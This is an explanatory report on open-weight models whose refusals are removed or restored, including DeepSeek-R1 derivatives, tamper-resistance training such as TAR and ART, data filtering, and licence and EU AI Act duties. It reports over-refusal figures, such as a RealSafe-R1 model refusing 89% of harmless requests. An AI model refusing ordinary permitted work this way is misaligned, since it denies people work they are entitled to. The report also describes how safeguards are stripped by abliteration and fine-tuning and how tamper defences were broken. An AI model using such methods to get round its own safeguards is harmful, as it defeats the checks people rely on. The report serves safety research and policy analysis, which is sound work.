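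Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page describes two tests. The first used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that DeepSeek-R1 had blocked. Microsoft writes that its model "blocked 99.3% of samples", but it must mean "answered", since it adds that this matched R1 1776. The second used 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either DeepSeek-R1 or R1 1776. Its general reasoning was about as good as DeepSeek-R1's. Microsoft therefore reduced both political refusals and harmful output, but it lists no test of whether the model became too cautious about other harmless requests.

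Too much caution was a serious problem in RealSafe-R1, five models from Tsinghua University, the company RealAI and two other Chinese universities. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*RealSafe-R1*, 2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 15,000 harmful requests, told it to refuse when it identified a clear risk, and trained DeepSeek's smaller distilled models on its reasoning and refusals. The table shows how often each model refused outright on XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and its average score on five tests of ability.

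| Weights | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5%, 85.5% | 18.0%, 72.0% | 37.6, 37.4 |
| 7 billion | 35.5%, 98.0% | 8.4%, 88.8% | 55.7, 56.0 |
| 8 billion | 24.5%, 87.0% | 6.8%, 35.6% | 54.1, 55.1 |
| 14 billion | 24.5%, 87.0% | 4.8%, 23.6% | 66.4, 68.7 |
| 32 billion | 26.5%, 81.0% | 4.8%, 18.8% | 69.7, 70.3 |

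Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe requests "slight", which is hard to accept when this 7-billion-weight model now refuses 89% of them. On the share-of-refusals measure alone, it would score 276%. The models still answered other questions, since their scores on 500 mathematics problems hardly changed and their programming scores fell by less than four points, but they had begun to refuse requests that merely sounded dangerous. The most likely cause is that all 15,000 examples ended in a refusal, so the training never rewarded a model for answering harmless questions that sounded alarming.

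Other developers have avoided increasing over-refusal. *SafeWork-R1*, a July 2025 project of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used reinforcement learning to further train DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight distilled model. According to *SafeWork-R1* (2025), harmful results on HarmBench fell from 21.8% to 0.5%, while the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered rose from 96.8% to 98.0%. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. The model's size may have helped, because over-refusal in RealSafe-R1 was also lowest in the largest version.

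Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes how the developers wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", then used supervised training and reinforcement learning. Huawei counted toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content among common harms, and said the model was nearly 100% successful against such harms. Success fell to 40% when testers disguised the requests, for instance as role-play, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. Huawei put the overall success rate at 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than several other models, including the original DeepSeek-R1. It said general performance fell by less than 1%.

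Perplexity would consider part of that success a failure. Huawei's overall score combines political silence with protection from harm, so people who want only protection from harm can't tell from it how much safer the model is. The name is also ambiguous, because China Unicom, a telecommunications company, had already used "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" for a different derivative, which it described in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

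### Putting refusals back into stripped models

Those developers started with models that still had some safety training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, call their method rank-one safety injection. In *Turning the Spell Around*, they also applied it to four models from the Dolphin series, whose makers train them to ignore safety.

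They first used a system prompt to tell each model to reject harmful requests. They compared its internal signals for 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and took the average difference as a "safety direction". Then they edited the weights to push the model slightly in that direction all the time:

W′ = W + α·s·wᵀ

W is a table of weights in the model and W′ is the edited table. The column s is the safety direction, the row wᵀ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength of the edit. Multiplying s by wᵀ produces a full table, called a rank-one matrix. The edit needs no further training. The researchers removed the system prompt before testing the models on 550 harmful requests.

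| Dolphin model | Refusals as published | After the edit | After an edit made without the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The models' knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed, and all four still answered more than 99% of ordinary requests. Those requests did not include the harmless but alarming-sounding kind that RealSafe-R1 wrongly refused, so the test may have missed some over-refusal.

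The 100% result overstates the edit's effect, because that Dolphin model already refused about two thirds of the requests. Its makers had removed much less than the word "uncensored" implies. The edit restored refusals of plain requests but did much less against harder ones. The rate of harmful answers fell from 54.7% to 47.2% on HarmBench and from 94.0% to 82.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts.

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that even uncensored models keep a hidden safety direction. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model can detect harm without refusing, and it would mean that stripping out safety behaviour often disconnects refusals rather than erasing what they depend on. But the direction may come from following the system prompt rather than from remaining safety training, since a model that follows instructions well will refuse when told to. When the researchers left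 the prompt out, three of the four models became less safe than before. Only the 8-billion-weight Llama improved. That is the experiment's best evidence that some safety training remains, though this model also had the most refusals left.

A useful control would be a base model that has never had safety training. If the same prompt and edit made it refuse as often, the Dolphin results would not be evidence that traces of safety training remain. The 8-bit copy of R1 1776 is stronger evidence in one respect, because its old refusals returned without such a prompt or any new training. Those refusals were political, but there is no obvious reason protective ones could not return the same way.

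### Who uses these versions, and who tests them

There is little public evidence about what users want. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for R1 1776 has shown 57,030 downloads in a month, about 200 times as many as the 284 on Microsoft's page for MAI-DS-R1, though the two counts may be for different months. Both models answer the political questions, and R1 1776's publicity and two-month head start may explain much of the gap, so the counts are weak evidence that people want less censorship and don't care about added safety. Other people have made at least 11 fine-tunes and 12 quantised copies of R1 1776.

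Companies that sell access to models seem to have lost interest in Microsoft's version. No provider has offered it on OpenRouter since 12 December 2025, according to the site's *MAI DS R1* page. Microsoft has since built its own reasoning model. Few people could run DeepSeek-R1-Safe themselves, because it needs at least eight of Huawei's AI servers.

There is even less evidence about testing before deployment, and the clearest case is a failure. Rager and colleagues noticed that Perplexity's paid service for R1 1776 was also censoring answers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the 8-bit copy. The company had tested its derivative with more than 1,000 prompts during development, far more than most makers report, but only at full precision. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

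## Training methods meant to make safeguards survive modification

When Perplexity stored R1 1776 with 8 bits per weight, refusals that it had trained out of the model came back. Developers of open-weight models want the refusals they train in to be just as hard to remove. They are looking for safeguards that stay in the weights when someone else trains or edits the model, or that at least take a lot of time, money or skill to remove.

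These training methods can probably do no more than make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Makers of household safes accept a similar limit. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

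### What a claim of resistance has to state

A developer who claims that a safeguard is resistant needs to state similar limits:

- How much training it withstands. Researchers usually count steps, each of which is one update of the weights on a batch of examples.
- What data that training uses. Harmful examples usually do more damage than harmless ones.
- What the other person can do. The extra training in *HARC*, for instance, addresses people who can only write prompts. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing against fine-tuning alone is not enough either, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its internal signals without training it.
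- How much ability the model keeps. A developer could make any safeguard permanent by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

A safeguard that usually survives ordinary fine-tuning is useful against accidental loss, such as when a bakery trains a model on customer questions. Against someone deliberately trying to remove the safeguard, its worst result matters more than its average, because that person can keep trying until something works.

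### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known method is tampering attack resistance, or TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first gave it an ordinary safeguard. In their main experiments, this suppressed knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons by pushing the model's internal signals for such text towards random values. They then trained the model in two nested loops:

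1. In the inner loop, the training program takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. In the outer loop, the program measures how much of the safeguard the copy has lost. It then updates the original model in the direction that would have left the copy safer, while trying to preserve the original's other abilities.
3. The program discards the copy and starts again from the updated original. For the weapons subjects, it made 750 of these updates.

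The training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁·E[ L₁(attack(θ); D₁) ] + λ₂·L₂(θ; D₂)

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks.
- D₁ is a set of dangerous text. L₁ is a loss that is low if the safeguard still works on this text after the attack.
- D₂ is a set of harmless text. L₂ is low if the model predicts this text well and its internal signals stay close to what they were before the two loops began.
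- λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

TAR differs from ordinary safety training mainly in that it measures a loss, L₁, on the model as it would be after tampering rather than on the current model.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original and the simulated attack lowers it to 0.42 in the copy. The program calculates that L₁ would fall if the copy's weight were slightly higher, so it raises the original's weight to, say, 0.51. This is an approximation because TAR treats the attack as if it always subtracted 0.08. An exact calculation would have to trace how a change to the original affects all 64 steps of the attack.

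Tamirisa and colleagues first chose an L₁ that reversed the attacker's goal, training the model to predict dangerous text as badly as possible. This disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. A loss that makes the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about each next word worked better, disrupting the attack through all the simulated steps.

The researchers tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

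| Subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, after attacks (average) | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

With the best of four other methods, the biology score rose back to 61.3% after the attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. But TAR also lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points.

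TAR did much less for refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version of Llama and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR version's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### How the reported durability came undone

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested the biology model that Tamirisa's team had published by repeating three of the original attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. In all three, the best run brought the biology score back above 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR, so an attacker whose first attempt failed could have succeeded by trying again. The published results were accurate, since they fell within the range of the five runs, but they happened to favour TAR.

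Small changes to the fine-tuning settings made the attacks succeed consistently. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that very large updates ruined the model. Common settings that keep training stable removed much of this protection.

Averaging results across attacks had also hidden a weakness in TAR. Of the 28 attacks in the early version, 20 used the same method and dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found could largely break TAR. LoRA therefore counted for 7% of the average, although a sensible attacker would always have chosen it.

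Most importantly, TAR must have hidden the restricted knowledge rather than removed it, because most of it returned when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless biology text, which the developers had wanted it to retain. An earlier version of the published model scored above 45% without further training when the testers changed only the format of the questions. The newer version fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

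RepNoise, a method with a similar aim, had the same problem. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, a RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and acknowledges that the method is less reliable against LoRA.

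### Defending refusals against direct edits

TAR and RepNoise were designed to resist fine-tuning, but people also remove refusals by abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested abliteration on versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the version with SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the whole model, abliteration raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73%. In the version with TAR, the rate rose only from 5% to 26%, but that version scored 47% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% for ordinary Llama.

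These rates overstate how often a single stripped model would comply, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions and counted a request as answered if any of them answered it. When they chose one version in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

They then proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to edits. Each round of training removes refusals from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. The table gives the success rate of abliteration with and without ART. The Llama figures differ from those above because they come from a separate experiment.

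| Model and other safeguard | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-1B, SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-1B, TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 99% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAR | 83% | 67% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the improvement from ART as 10% to 20%, which is about right where ART was added to another safeguard. ART alone cut the attack success rate by 34 to 44 points, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. ART alone also made the plain Gemma model refuse 11% of ordinary requests, up from none. In the best result in the table, attacks still succeeded about half the time.

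### Tampering with 21 models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench*, which subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most damaging settings for each model instead of relying on one set. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

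The researchers counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some results would have been misleading. When they maximised harmfulness alone, for example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged would be little help to a criminal.

After tampering, all 21 models reached harmfulness scores above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. One of these defences, TAR, reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the ability test, compared with 45% for ordinary Llama. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 points of that 27-point drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so being larger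 did not protect these models.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also added seven defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Results were better when they limited the tampering to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful. Under those conditions, a defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It did little against the same attack at full strength. Such defences may therefore be worth having against careless fine-tuning, though a determined person can defeat them.

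### Leaving the knowledge out

All these models learned dangerous things in their main training, and the developers then tried to stop them from passing the knowledge on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep such knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for some of them. Their filter has two stages:

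1. A program searches every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents in the main dataset passed this stage and needed no further check.
2. A small AI classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to contain dangerous knowledge.

For the first 500 billion tokens, the team used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion, they used a milder filter that included the classifier, which reduced the share removed from about 9% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

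The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

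That is still not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They think the main obstacle would be the data. Their dataset is a fairly harmless stand-in for the information an attacker would need, yet creating it and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

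A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A search tool could supply documents in the same way. When the researchers added circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts how the model processes dangerous text, the models failed even with the summary in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

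O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right documents may not need the model much. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could still explain a difficult paper to someone who would not understand it alone.

Filtering might not work as well on a leading model. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, had no chat training and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers publish too little about their filters for a proper comparison.

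### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than a refusal

Changing a model's weights can remove a refusal by accident, because the change only has to disturb a fairly small mechanism. But fine-tuning can add a missing fact only if the training data contains it. Training on a bakery's 1,000 questions about allergens won't teach a model virology, however often it is repeated, and neither will rounding the weights. Someone could presumably restore the knowledge by merging the model with one that has it, or by distilling from one.

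Qi and colleagues argue that if a developer has removed knowledge from a model rather than merely hidden it, training on unrelated data should not bring it back. TAR failed this test. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models passed, but circuit breaking on its own quickly stopped working. The two tests were not equally hard, because Qi's team used biology text and O'Brien's used general text, but the difference is what we would expect if filtering prevents a model from learning something and later training only hides it.

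Filtering can't replace refusals, however. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a fake review, and a developer could not remove every example of lying from the training data. Two other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can leave out. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

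### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still test what tampering would achieve. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and not much more capable than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

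This is a release check rather than a defence, because it leaves the published model as easy to modify as before. A developer who gets a bad result can still keep the weights private. A good result is less conclusive, because it depends on the methods and data available at the time, and the weights will still be public when better ones arrive. If developers compare each new model only with existing open models, a series of slightly more dangerous releases may also add up to a large increase in risk.

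Such checks were apparently rare. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence of any by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### What resistance costs other users

Most people who modify a model have legitimate reasons, and training it to resist modification can make it less useful to them. TAR made Llama worse at general knowledge and conversation for everyone who downloaded it. TAR also takes a lot of compute to apply, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Filtering the training data affects legitimate users too. A vaccine researcher who starts from a filtered model has one that knows less about viruses, because the blocklist removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

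Safeguards that make fine-tuning fail could cause more trouble. A hospital that trains a model on poisoning cases, or a security company that trains one on malicious software, uses data that looks harmful. SEAM is designed to damage a model that learns from harmful examples, and it might damage these models too. The experiments here mostly measured general ability and unnecessary refusals, which would not reveal this problem.

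Filtering interferes less with other people's work. Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects works as usual. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use the missing facts if they are in the prompt, a weakness that helps legitimate users such as the vaccine researcher.

Refusals that resist removal are harder to defend on these grounds, because they would protect whatever a developer trained in, good or bad. Perplexity and Microsoft could make DeepSeek-R1 discuss Tiananmen Square because its political refusals were easy to remove. DeepSeek could have used an effective method for resisting modification to keep those refusals in place.

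## Licences and legal duties that follow the weights

Perplexity and Microsoft had DeepSeek's permission to change R1, because DeepSeek had released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify a model and publish the result. Some developers instead ban certain uses of their models in the licence, and a few forbid removing the safeguards. Editing the weights doesn't remove such a ban, but the ban has little effect unless people pass it on with each copy and someone is able and willing to enforce it.

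### What the licences require

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not restrict how a model is used. People who publish a derivative must include the licence text and the copyright notices, but they can remove all of the model's refusal behaviour without breaking either licence.

Other licences pass rules on use from one copy to the next, much as copyleft does for source code in the office suites. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, require anyone who distributes a model or a derivative to include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" governing it, and to give recipients the full terms. A model trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly counts as a derivative, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

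Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The OpenRAIL licences, one of which covers the image generator Stable Diffusion, ban uses such as spreading false information to harm people. Anyone who publishes a derivative must impose the same bans on its users.

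Many developers train their models to refuse requests that would break their acceptable use policies, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A rule against phishing may therefore appear in the licence and also be trained into the model. If someone removes the model's tendency to refuse, the rule remains only in the licence.

Meta and Google also have rules about removing safeguards. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids acting "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". This clearly covers stripping out the model's refusals. The policy also forbids helping others do this, so it may cover people who write removal tools for Llama 4. Because it specifies "intentionally", it does not cover a business that weakens the refusals by accident. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent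 safety filters", which is less clear. A filter is usually a separate program, so someone who edited the refusals out of Gemma's weights could argue that they had not circumvented one.

| Licence | Rules on use | Forbids removing safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | None | No |
| OpenRAIL | A list of banned uses | No |
| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | A prohibited use policy | Yes, if refusals count as "safety filters" |
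| Llama 4 | An acceptable use policy | Yes, if intentional |
| GLM-5.3 | A security review for the largest hosting companies | No |

### The licence of GLM-5.3

Some reports say that GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, but its Hugging Face page lists its own licence, "glm-5.3". Blanco found that the text follows MIT's almost word for word and adds an explicit right to fine-tune the model and make derivatives. The reports probably confuse GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 or the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which both have the ordinary MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted at the model's launch that Z.ai had not yet announced the licence.

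Z.ai added one condition, which applies to companies that sell access to models, for running or fine-tuning, and whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before they use GLM-5.3 or a derivative commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that the licence does not define "affiliates", so it is unclear who needs a review.

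The GLM-5.3 licence requires large cloud companies to get Z.ai's approval before selling access to the model, even if they leave its refusals intact. This condition does not affect the people who remove refusals, so a hobbyist can publish a version without them and still comply with the licence.

### Which way licences are moving

Up to 2025, models with use policies were gaining download share from models that anyone could use for any purpose, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Western developers have since moved towards licences without use restrictions. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026 and presented this in *Gemma 4* (2026) as part of its long support for open source. Brand and Lambert report that Meta has also switched to Apache 2.0.

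Some leading Chinese developers have made their licences stricter, but mostly in their commercial terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from companies that run the model for others or fine-tune it as a service. MiniMax's licence for M3 requires one from companies above a certain revenue, though it also prohibits some uses.

Removing the safety training from an older Gemma model may break Google's terms, but doing the same to Gemma 4 does not. Google gave up a legal argument against the practice, but perhaps not much protection, since people were already publishing such versions of the older models on Hugging Face.

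### How terms get lost between copies

The family-tree study by Laufer and colleagues also compared the licence labels on 320,065 pairs of models, each consisting of a parent and a model made from it. The label had changed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. About 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering of licences that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive or copyleft. Gemma's licence, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

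Small losses add up over generations, as they do with refusals. If every generation had a 15% chance of changing the licence label, about 44% of lineages (0.85⁵) would keep the original label through five generations. The real chance must vary, because permissive labels are more stable than restrictive ones.

A changed licence label does not prove a breach. Google lets people put their own terms on their modifications to Gemma, provided these don't conflict with Google's. A Hugging Face page has only one licence label, so a careful developer could choose "Apache 2.0" for their own changes and include Google's terms in a file. But a user who sees only the label will think there are no rules on use. That mistake gives the user no extra rights, because a fine-tuner cannot grant permissions that Google withheld.

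Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. About 67% of all the models had a model card, the description file on a model's page. Models in family trees almost always had one, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Around 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A maker who relies on a template is unlikely to mention whether the model's refusals changed, even if they know.

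Most of the loss seems to occur when developers build applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models and found 136,375 GitHub projects whose code used one of the more popular ones. Their breakdown of licences covers only 605,367 of the models, presumably because the rest listed none. They then checked 362,424 links between a model and a project:

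- In 35.5% of the links, the project's licence conflicted with the model's.
- In 84.9% of those conflicts, a model with a special AI licence, such as Llama's, was in a project with a permissive licence.
- Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept the special terms. For models with copyleft licences, the figure was 25.3%.

The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they applied two older sets of rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2%. The older rules do miss the duties in AI licences, as the researchers argue, but the new rules may overcount conflicts. A program that makes the user's computer download a Llama model from Hugging Face does not itself distribute the model. Its developer can arguably put any licence on the program's own code, while the user gets Meta's terms from the model's page. The 0.4% is therefore stronger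 evidence that developers rarely mention the terms than that nearly all of them break the law.

Permissive licences have few conditions, but people neglect those too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache or BSD). Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications, 74.2% had both. Even when a model had the right notices, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept them.

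The researchers warn that without these documents a user may have no valid permission, because ordinary copyright would apply. That seems unlikely to cause trouble often, since a developer who labels a model "MIT" evidently wants people to use it and would struggle to convince a court otherwise. The finding matters more as evidence of developers' habits. If they don't copy a text file, which takes no effort, few will pass on a use policy that restricts their own users.

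### Who could sue, and over what

Normally only the developer who issued a licence can sue someone for breaking it. A person who lost money to a phishing message from a Llama model with its safety training removed normally could not, because they are not a party to Meta's licence. Meta could sue, but it would have to choose between two legal grounds, and both have weaknesses.

The first is contract, which binds the people who agreed to it. Google's terms treat anyone who uses Gemma as having agreed, wherever they got their copy. That claim is plausible for a company that downloaded the model from Google's page and accepted the terms there. It is much weaker against somebody who downloaded a stripped copy from a stranger's account under an MIT label and never saw Google's terms.

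Copyright does not require an agreement, so a developer who held copyright in a model's weights could enforce it even against people who never accepted the licence. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences as conditions of copyright, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues note. But those cases concerned code written by people, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights. American law requires a human author. Developers can argue that they qualify because they choose the data, design the training and write many of the examples. Others can argue that a program calculates the weights and no person decides their values. If that argument succeeds, a licence like Gemma's binds only the people who agreed to it.

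No court appears to have settled the question, and no developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. As *From Hugging Face to GitHub* observes, lawyers and courts have concentrated almost entirely on whether developers may train on other people's work. The nearest precedent is from March 2023, when Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading leaked copies of the first LLaMA model, and GitHub removed the program. A website can comply with such a notice without deciding whether the copyright exists, so developers may find it easier to get copies stripped of their refusals taken down than to win a lawsuit.

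Enforcing Gemma's licence might not achieve much. If Google ends someone's licence for a breach, that person must delete every copy of the model, but Google cannot check whether they have. Google also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it can do so remotely only on a hosted service, not on someone else's computer. Under its terms, disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and the other party may be anonymous and in another country. Enforcement would also risk annoying the developers Google wants to attract.

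Laufer and colleagues suspect that the pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. That fits their data, although carelessness would produce much the same pattern. Licences probably have most influence on large companies, which are easy to locate and have lawyers who read the terms. Those companies are unlikely to publish a model with its safety training removed anyway.

### When someone who modifies a model has duties in the EU

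Legislation avoids some of these problems because it applies whether or not anyone passed on a licence. The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly one that can do many tasks, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

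Someone who modifies a model may become a provider too. Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July of that year, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of a significant change, the Commission uses computing power:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

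Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. People who modify a model often don't know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it. The law firm Freshfields explains that they should then use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

Llama-3.1-8B, which several researchers have stripped, can serve as an example. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for every token. The model has 8 billion weights and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the original training took roughly

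6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples of compliance, each 500 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That is 1.5 million tokens, and the computing needed is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The threshold is more than 3 million times higher. Editing the refusal direction out of the weights would take even less computing, because it requires no training.

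Anthropic's $4,400 removal of GLM-5.3's refusals would also fall below the threshold. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and continuously performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, $4,400 buys 2,200 hours, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 400 times as much. Even the lower fallback threshold, for other models, is about four times as much.

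The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold, and that people who modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This protects the many developers who adapt a model for a harmless purpose, such as a hospital or a two-person company that could hardly produce the documents the Act requires of Google.

But computing power measures how much work a change took, and removing refusals takes very little. A company that spent millions of euros teaching a model Icelandic and Maltese could cross the threshold and become a provider. Someone who removed GLM-5.3's refusals as thoroughly as Anthropic did would stay below it, although removing refusals surely increases the risk more.

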